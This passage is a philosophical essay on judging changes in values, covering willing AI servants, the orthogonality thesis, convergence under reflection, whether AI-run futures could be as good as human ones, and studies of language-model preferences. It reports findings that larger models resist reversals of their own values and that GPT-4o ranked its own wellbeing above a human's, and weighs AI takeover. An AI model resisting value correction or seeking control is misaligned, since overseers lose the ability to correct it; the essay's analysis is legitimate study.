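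A simpler objection seems to be that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman agrees that something must be wrong with the reasoning, but she doesn't think this objection explains what. Someone might reply that both choices are reasonable if the girl will be glad either way, but Harman thinks conceiving at fourteen is still unreasonable.

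The girl also can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. But Mary will be passionately glad if she has a fifth child, and only mildly satisfied at having been prudent if she doesn't. Even if we could put the 10 and the 9 in the table on the same scale, the choice with the larger number might just be the one that creates the more intense attachment.

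Harman thinks future gladness can still be evidence. In her own case, she will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it really is better. Her gladness is a sign that she should work, but it is not what makes working the right choice.

A person's approval is evidence that an outcome is good, by whatever standard we use, if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose 90% of the people who benefit from a certain change are glad of it, and so are 30% of the people it harms. If we start out thinking benefit and harm are equally likely, learning that someone is glad raises the chance that they benefited to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But if the change makes everyone glad whether it benefits or harms them, the chance stays at 50%. The maximiser designed its million minds to approve of paperclips, so their approval is no evidence that paperclips are good.

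Harman says the girl's choice would be worse in the ways she should care about, a judgement that neither column of the table provides. A realist can easily explain this judgement. An antirealist has to find the standard in the girl's own values, which may be possible if she already cares about her education and being a good mother. This is harder in the army case, because someone who likes being lazy now and would later like being tough may have no other value that settles the matter.

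### Affirming a life and what made it possible

R. Jay Wallace draws a more disturbing conclusion from the case of the young mother in his book *The View from Here* (2013). According to *Replies*, his response to critics, to be attached to a person or a project is to affirm their existence unconditionally. The mother cannot wish, on balance, that she had not conceived, because then her child would not exist. Wallace compares her attitude to an intention to do the same again if she could go back, even though she was wrong to do it the first time.

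Wallace argues that anyone who affirms a person's existence is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, just as anyone who intends an end is committed to the means it requires. A philosopher who is attached to their work may have to affirm the oppression and inequality that helped to create elite universities. Any past war or famine might have been necessary for the existence of someone we love. Our attachments may therefore commit us to affirming events that could not deserve to be affirmed. Wallace calls this a modest form of nihilism, and relates it to Nietzsche's idea that to affirm life is to will that all of history happen again.

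One of Wallace's main examples is a character in Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck" who is loosely based on the painter Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin abandons his family in Paris to paint in the South Seas, without knowing whether he will succeed. If he succeeds, he will look back as an artist whose whole life depends on having left, and he will be unable to wish that he had stayed. Wallace reads Williams as thinking that this inability to regret the decision justified it after the fact. Wallace disagrees, because he thinks that Gauguin, like the young mother, did something he ought not to have done and cannot now regret on balance.

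Wallace seems right about this. Gauguin's gladness is some evidence that his painting went well, because he would probably have regretted leaving if it had gone badly. But if he cared enough about his art, he would be equally glad whether his family coped or starved, so his gladness is no evidence that it was right to leave them.

Wallace's critics try to limit how far affirmation spreads. Jimmy Lenman points out that the child could have existed without the teenage pregnancy, for example if doctors had frozen the embryo and implanted it years later. The mother can therefore affirm her child and still deplore the way it came about. Wallace agrees that she can wish her child had come about differently, but thinks she also faces a more realistic question, which is whether she would have things otherwise given that her child would in fact never have existed if she had not conceived when she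 did.

Jules Holroyd asks why regret does not spread to past conditions as affirmation supposedly does. Wallace replies with the example of a fire that destroys a beautiful building. Someone who regrets the fire need not regret that anyone put up the building, even though the fire could not have happened without it. They need only regret whatever was enough to cause the fire in the circumstances, such as an act of arson. Nagel suggests that the commitment to affirm might weaken as we go further back in time, but Wallace thinks any such limit would be arbitrary.

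Karen Jones asks why we have to take a stand on the past. People can cherish their children and work hard for their future without deciding whether the events that led to them should have happened. Wallace admits we can value things in this way, but he thinks our lives would be poorer if we did. He asks whether we would want lovers who had no view on whether we should have come into their lives.

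This question makes more sense when asked about lovers than about famines. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can refuse to say whether the war should have happened without loving them any less. Wallace himself thinks these commitments matter little compared with how we treat people from now on.

Even if Wallace is right, affirming something is different from judging it to be good. Suppose the maximiser's million minds come to love one another. By Wallace's reasoning, they would be committed to affirming the destruction of humanity, because none of them would exist without it, but they could still agree that it was an atrocity.

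### Agents made to want their lot

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large animal walks up to a table and recommends parts of itself to the diners. It was bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. Arthur Dent is horrified, but one of his companions replies that eating an unwilling animal would be worse.

The animal's desire to be eaten doesn't establish whether anyone should have bred it. But the companion has a point about eating it, since the animal already exists and would be disappointed if people refused.

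In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen defends creating willing servants. He imagines artificial people who have the same moral importance as humans and enjoy clean, folded laundry as much as we enjoy a fine meal. He finds it hard to see what is wrong with creating them and letting them do what they love.

The main objection is that their designers would deprive them of autonomy. In reply, Petersen imagines that natural selection eventually produces humans who are born with a passion for making others happy. He thinks it would not be wrong to give birth to one. He then imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes a molecular duplicate of this human. Since the two are exactly alike, he thinks that if one is free, so is the other. He adds that an artificial person could reflect on a powerful desire and decide not to act on it, as Gandhi did when he fasted. He suspects that people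 who object are thinking of brainwashing, in which the victim already has other desires.

If Petersen is right, the servants are not wronged in any way they would recognise. They had no earlier wishes to frustrate, and they are glad to be as they are.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, doubt that this defence would apply to the AI systems that companies are likely to build. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose developers want her to be safe and useful. The developers can't give her the right values from the start, so they have to train her for a very long time, repeatedly erasing thoughts and altering goals they don't like. Emma may end up devoted to her work, but earlier versions of her had other goals, so her case does involve something like brainwashing.

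Bradley and Saad also consider Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its designers have given it an overwhelming desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It knows that they gave it this desire, and it feels ecstatic as it dissolves. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and creating it would be wrong. Its designers might also wrong it by giving it no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

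The developers might ask for Emma's consent instead, but she could not consent in advance to the process that makes her willing to consent. Her consent should also be informed, but the developers have to deceive her to test how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad add that we should demand stronger evidence of consent when someone agrees to serious harm for other people's benefit. We are more careful about consent from someone offering a kidney to a stranger than from a patient agreeing to routine treatment.

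*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that creating AI servants would impair their autonomy even if they had wanted to serve since they first existed, enjoyed it, were free to leave, and never had to do anything immoral. Such a servant cooks because a human wants to eat and cleans because a human wants a clean room, so it never has a goal that is independent of what somebody else wants. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is completely devoted to serving her husband. He also thinks it matters that the servant's makers chose its desires to suit themselves, and so created it as a tool.

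Bales therefore has to reject Petersen's claim that exact duplicates must be equally free. He relies on a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth a more relaxed one. A dean hypnotises Beth so that her psychology matches Ann's. Beth now seems much less autonomous than Ann, though they are alike in every relevant way except their histories.

The case shows that someone can be wronged without recognising it, because Beth is now as happy with her habits as Ann is. It gives less support to the claim that a servant created from nothing is wronged, because the dean overrode what Beth used to care about and the servant had no earlier values to override. Bales can still compare the servant to the devoted wife, but the wife presumably has other wishes that she neglects. Someone who thinks autonomy means acting on values one endorses can reasonably side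 with Petersen.

*Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (2024) discusses another objection, that creating willing servants would be wrong because their designers would have a manipulative attitude, even if the servants kept their autonomy and suffered no net harm. Because this is a criticism of the designers, it could be correct even if the servants' lives were good and the world was better for containing them.

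### Four rules for changing values

We can judge a change in someone's values by the values they had before, by the values they have afterwards, by the values common to both, or by a standard independent of both. An independent standard could give any verdict, depending on its content. The other rules give these results:

| Case | Prior values | Later values | Values common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
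| Staying or changing, as in the first table | Stay | Change | No verdict |
| Parfit's first injection | Refuse it | Depends on whether the addict likes being one | Refuse it, because it brings only a daily chore |
| Creating a willing servant | The servant has none | Create it | The servant has none |

Prior values are the natural choice for antirealists who are deciding what to do, since those are the values they have. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses the view that, apart from reasons to take the means to what we want, only our current desires give us reasons. He imagines a young hiker who leaps from rock to rock along a cliff and truly doesn't care whether he ends up in a wheelchair. On this view, the hiker has no reason to be careful. Shemmer thinks we often misjudge what we care about, so we are sometimes justified in treating our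 future reasons as if they already counted.

An agent who judges outcomes by its prior values can still accept some changes to those values. A child who finds novels dull may still want an education that will change their taste, because they want to know what they are missing. Based on the same values, they can refuse Parfit's injection, because it would give them a new desire without teaching them anything.

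Evaluator-relative theories also seem to favour prior values when someone is deciding what to do. Sen said that we are not free to choose the position from which we should evaluate outcomes. But a girl who decides to have a child is choosing whether she will later occupy the position of that child's mother. If she should evaluate the choice from the position she is in now, she can't yet appeal to a mother's reasons. Once she has the child, those reasons apply, and on a relative theory both rankings could be correct at the time. (Harman's own explanation is different. She thinks that it becomes reasonable for the mother to prefer what is still the worse outcome.)

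Some antirealists give later values more weight. David Sobel argues that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. Shemmer objects that someone who expects to become obsessed with money would then have to start working towards that life today, even if it doesn't appeal to them now. Even if Sobel is right, his principle doesn't settle whether to stay the same or change, because your future reasons depend on which you choose.

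Preference utilitarians can judge an outcome by the agent's later values if they think that creating and satisfying a new preference makes the world better. But they would then have a reason to create as many easily satisfied agents as possible, including animals that want people to eat them. They can avoid this result by following Fehige, who denies that creating and satisfying a new preference makes the world better. They could also treat the earlier and later selves as two people and add up their preferences, but would need to decide how much weight to give each.

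Anyone can adopt the rule of judging by common values, because it requires only that both sets of values agree. Harman considers a version on which you should do something if you know you will reasonably prefer to have done it whether or not you do it. Her plan to work on her paper passes, because she would wish she had worked even if she went to the film. The girl's plan to conceive doesn't pass, because she won't wish she had conceived if she waits. Harman leaves open whether the principle has exceptions. Its main weakness is that it often gives no answer, and the more completely a process changes someone, the less there is left to judge it by. For a realist, agreement between earlier and later values is also weak evidence if both came from the same source, such as natural selection.

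Realists can use a standard independent of all attitudes, though they still have to say what it is and how they know it. Antirealists can't, but they can use one that doesn't depend on the attitudes a particular change creates. If Yudkowsky is right that "good" refers to the values humans actually have, nobody can make A good by creating minds that love it.

The human rewired by the maximiser would have done anything to prevent the operation, and afterwards she would fight anyone who tried to reverse it. If she has kept none of her old values, she and her earlier self have no shared values by which to judge it. A hedonist would have to call the operation an improvement if she feels happier among the paperclips than she did in the settlement. On Yudkowsky's account, it was a disaster however she feels about it now.

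## Whether reflection would bring different agents to the same verdict

The human and the rewired woman she becomes share no values, so neither can give the other a reason to change her mind. They might still agree about A if each learned all the relevant facts, made her values consistent, and had as long as she wanted to think. If every agent would reach the same verdict this way, the human and the maximiser could move from their partial standpoints to a shared one. If not, each may have only its own values to judge by. A shared standpoint would require more than shared beliefs, because the maximiser could judge A worthless and still go on making paperclips.

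### Agreement and truth

Realism about value doesn't require different agents to converge on the same verdict. There are facts about the distant past that nobody will ever discover, and a realist can say that some facts about value are also beyond discovery. Perhaps an agent has to be capable of friendship to see why friendship matters, in which case the maximiser could think forever without seeing it. Reflection that only makes an agent's values consistent could even lead it further from the truth, if it started from bad enough values.

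Convergence wouldn't establish realism either. Suppose every agent in the universe ranked C above A after reflection. They might agree because they all evolved in groups, and creatures with no interest in their own kind died out. Or Kantian antirealists might be right that there are values every agent must have, and the agreement might come from those values.

Agreement can still be evidence that there are truths about value. Astronomers in different countries agree about how far away the Moon is because its distance affects all their measurements. If agents with unrelated histories agreed about value, one possible explanation would be that they had all discovered the same truth. If they kept disagreeing, a realist would have to explain why so many good reasoners had missed the truth. Antirealists also have a practical reason to care whether agents would agree, since the human could persuade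 a maximiser that would give up paperclips on reflection, and would not need to fight it.

### Intelligence and final goals

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent dimensions. The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

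Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis in 2013 partly by arguing that if it were false, there would have to be some goal that no efficient agent could pursue, however hard people tried to build one that did. It is hard to believe that making as many paperclips as possible is such a goal. If people had a machine that could answer any practical question, they could ask it which actions would produce the most paperclips and have a robot carry them out.

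The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom said that, by this definition, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be extremely intelligent even if he lacked the sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational agent would have.

Realists can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. It implies that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but leaves open whether paperclips are worth having. The thesis does conflict with the more optimistic view that anything clever enough would discover what is good and pursue it. It also doesn't establish which goals are likely, since people will build only some possible machines and will train them in particular ways.

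### Petersen's argument that a superintelligence would be ethical

Steve Petersen, who defends creating willing servants, thinks the way machines acquire their goals might lead them to ethics. He starts, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap, or if nobody has any paper left to clip. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

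Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by seeking coherence, which means trying to make its goals, plans and beliefs fit together without treating any of them as beyond revision. He is answering the objection that such learning is impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. He thinks people also learn goals through coherence. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, he seems to have found a better goal, not just a better way of reaching his old one.

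Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. Parfit's man, whose attitude to Tuesdays changes every week, hardly counts as a single agent. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a separate successor, so its goals have to cohere with its successors' goals. It will also notice that it is a successor itself, since human designers built it for a purpose of their own, presumably to make paperclips that people could use.

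Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between its goals and anyone else's, even if its designer were a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips. Her goals, too, would have grown out of other people's. He says that making all these goals cohere "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

He is right that uncertainty about a goal can change what an agent does, even if the agent cares about nobody. Suppose the maximiser thinks there is a probability p that only usable paperclips count, in which case A scores 0 and B scores 1. Otherwise anything clip-shaped counts, and A scores 1 and B scores 0.05, as before. If we put both sets of scores on one scale, the expected scores are

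A: 1 − p and B: p + 0.05(1 − p),

so B is better if p is more than about 0.49. This saves the settlers, but only because they use stationery. If a few prisoners clipping paper all day would make the paperclips usable, the maximiser would have no reason to let anyone else live.

The step from coherence to shared ends is weaker, because learning what a predecessor wanted is different from wanting it. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family bakery can understand exactly what they hoped for, see how their hopes shaped her, and become a dentist without contradicting herself. Petersen's argument works only if the designers' goals affect what the machine wants, not only how it interprets its instructions.

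The lack of a sharp line between agents doesn't make everyone's goals the machine's own, just as red and orange are different colours even though one shades into the other. Petersen borrows Bostrom's idea that we might identify software agents over time by their goals rather than their bodies. By that test, a human who wants something other than paperclips is not part of the same agent as the maximiser. Petersen replies that while the machine is still working out its goal, there is no settled fact about whose goals it shares. This gives the machine a reason to study many agents' goals, but it could still reach coherence by ignoring most of them. Coherence doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get, and Gibbard's Caligula is perfectly coherent.

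Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because several plausible claims must all be true. (Six independent claims, each with an 82% chance, would give the same figure.) He makes an exception for machines whose goal is simple enough to write down, such as making as many clips as possible of a fixed alloy, shape and size. Such a machine would have nothing to learn, and he concedes that "we would still be in serious trouble". The maximiser in A, as people usually imagine it, is such a machine.

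### Why people agree about health and wealth

Before reflection, people's values are much closer to each other's than to a maximiser's. Whatever their religion or philosophy, most people want health, wealth and some control over their own lives. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to doubt that this agreement will last.

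Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences wants people to be healthy because ill people can't do what they want. Neither thinks health is good in itself. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people will have to decide what to do with their health and wealth, and technology may let each pursue their own ideal much further. The hedonist's ideal life might become unvarying bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other would consider a poor life.

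People also have practical reasons to agree, or to say they do. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Most people have not reflected on their values for very long. Forethought compares reflection to walking. If two people set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Parfit was more hopeful in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, as if their supporters had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. If he is right, further reflection could reduce disagreement. But his argument is about which acts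 are wrong, and people who agree about that can still disagree about which futures are best.

History offers some support for optimism, since many societies have turned against slavery and even dictatorships now tend to call themselves democracies. But these changes may have other explanations. Industrial economies may reward liberal values, or the countries that won the major wars may have spread theirs. Many groups also won their rights by campaigning for them, which animals such as chickens cannot do. And people with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction.

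Superintelligent advisers might help people agree by correcting their factual mistakes and bad inferences. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about what the consequences would be, and better evidence could settle that. But people would also have to want to follow the advice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would think their partner no more important than a stranger, and still buy the present.

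Forethought also suggests that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but the truth may strike most of them as alien. They may prefer not to find out if moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, or find out and carry on as before if they don't. If antirealism is true, people will be more willing to follow their own reflective values, but those values need not match. People will start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, for instance about how much weight to give a theory's simplicity when the theory contradicts an intuition. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best.

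This last example is less damaging than it seems. An antirealist about value can still think there is a fact about how pleasant an experience is, and the two utilitarians could try to discover it. The essay's standard is also very high, since it requires people to agree closely enough to reach a future with most of the possible value. Two people could disagree forever about the ideal form of bliss and still both prefer C to A.

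Different agents might not need to agree for the future to go very well. Suppose that most people want a comfortable and familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, though they would still judge each other's galaxies differently. Forethought thinks such trades are more likely than universal agreement to lead to a very good future.

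### Whether people are paperclippers to each other

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. A powerful agent with all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future, or with one where everyone lives in a machine that simulates a happy life. If they would still think so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are not much better than paperclip maximisers.

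Carlsmith uses an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to explain how this could happen. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share track for part of their route, so at first it doesn't matter which train you take. Then the lines divide, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, people developed their moral views by thinking about familiar cases, where those views mostly agree. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, both approve of painkillers. But if each controlled a universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might choose D.

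Yudkowsky thinks reflection works differently for facts and for values. Someone with false beliefs will make predictions that fail, but nothing similar happens to someone with strange values. He says there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning different sets of values that would each stay the same after their owner reflected on them. The maximiser, with its single goal, already seems to be at such a fixpoint. Agents converge only if reflection takes them all to the same one.

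Different agents may still disagree after reflection. Yudkowsky uses this as a reason to fear machines, but Carlsmith asks why it doesn't apply to people as well. Human beings have similar genes, bodies and upbringings, which may be enough for them to reach the same verdict. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Selfishness makes the claim harder to believe, because two perfect egoists who understood everything would still each want the best for themselves.

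Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they controlled the universe, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with unlimited power. People have always lived among others with different values, partly by making sure nobody gets that much power. In reply, one reader pointed out that every new person has slightly different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. Few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason.

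### Futures run by AI systems

People who work on AI safety disagree about how bad a less extreme version of A would be. In this version, AI systems take control of the future and pursue goals of their own, which are not human goals but are more complicated than making paperclips.

A utilitarian has some reason to think that a machine civilisation might be no worse than a human one. Utilitarians count happiness or satisfied preferences no matter who has them, and a human's desire for a luxury watch is hardly nobler than a machine's desire for a paperclip. If the machines were conscious and enjoyed getting what they wanted, their civilisation could contain as much welfare as ours, or even more. But few people are utilitarians, and many would rather protect a wilderness than replace it with computers running happy minds.

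The usual reply is that very good outcomes rarely happen by accident. An agent trying to produce happiness could probably produce far more of it, with the same resources, than workers would happen to feel while doing something else. The value of the future therefore depends mostly on whether whoever controls it wants to create good lives. Some humans want this now, and more might after reflection.

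One argument for human control uses a simple model with a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including yours. If each set held by someone in control gets an equal share of the future, yours gets a thousandth under human control. If an AI system is in control and its values are chosen at random from the million, your values' expected share is a millionth. However, an AI system that learned from human writing would not have random values. The argument also counts against control by future generations of humans, whose values will differ from ours, though probably by less. And it shows only that you have a reason to want your own values in charge, and the maximiser has the same reason to want its own in charge.

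The conclusion depends heavily on guesses about what each side would do. Suppose you expect humans to achieve two thirds of what you would achieve with the same resources, and AI systems to achieve a ninth. Human control is then worth six times as much to you as AI control. If extinction with no successor is worth 0, an attempt to keep humans in control is better than an AI takeover as long as the attempt has less than a five in six chance of ending in such an extinction. If you expect AI systems to do just as well as humans, you should not accept any such risk, at least if you consider only the long-term future and not the people alive now.

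Some of the disagreement is about value, and some of it is about what would happen:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is it good to satisfy the desires of an unconscious system? | A theory of welfare |
| Is it bad in itself if the human species ends? | A view about value, which most utilitarians reject |
| Would these systems be conscious? | Facts about the systems and a theory of consciousness |
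| Would they want to create good lives? | A guess about the results of training |
| Would human beings want to, after reflection? | A guess about how far human values converge |

The guesses about consciousness are especially uncertain. Octopuses and humans both seem conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness arises fairly easily in complicated minds. But an animal has to learn and act with the same brain, while engineers can train a system first and use it later, so pleasure and pain may have solved a problem that machines don't have.

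A conscious AI system could also deserve kindness without deserving control. If it can suffer, people should not torture it, but it might still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Sympathy for the system is relevant only to what is good for it, not to what is good according to its values.

Anyone who is unsure has a reason to keep humans in control for now, because humans could still hand over control later, while AI systems might never give it back. But this option is valuable only if humans would use the time to reflect and then choose well, so its value depends on the same guess about whether humans would converge.

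### What language models prefer

Some evidence about AI systems' values comes from language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the order swapped, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

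They then looked for a utility function that would fit each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. Utility functions fitted the larger models better. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in less than 1% of the sampled cases.

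Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by the cosine similarity between their lists of utilities, which is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the lists are at right angles. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Utilities also varied less among models with similar high scores than among models with similar low scores.

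Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this pattern arises because the models learned from much of the same text. We might also expect it if more capable agents were discovering what is good, but shared text is a simpler explanation. They compared models of different abilities and did not ask any model to reflect on its values and revise them. Larger models gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which suggests that greater ability may make an agent more protective of its existing values.

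Some of these values would be strange to count as discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may not share these preferences or continue the trend towards similarity.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely models match human preferences in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A model with ten times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, is about 21% closer to human preferences. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would still be 62% as far away. The larger models also varied less in how close they came, but the results don't show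 whether they are approaching a common moral outlook that reflects their training data or are just more consistent. Because the study compares models with human preferences, even a perfect match would not show that a model's moral judgments were correct.

Other measurements show less agreement. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the choices of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But its tests involve choices about things like restaurants and shopping, where even a realist would not expect everyone to want the same thing. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) notes that earlier tests on moral questions found model-specific patterns. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) finds that the values a model expresses can also change with the length of its answer and how people use it. A model that has to reply with one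 letter may therefore seem to have different values from the same model writing an essay.

Even perfect agreement among these models would be weak evidence for realism. They learned about value from humans, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement among philosophers who share an evolutionary history. A better test would use agents that developed their values independently, such as aliens, or machines that evolved in a simulated world without human writing. If such agents came to rank C above A after long reflection, a realist would have much better evidence, though Street could still ask whether similar pressures had shaped them all.
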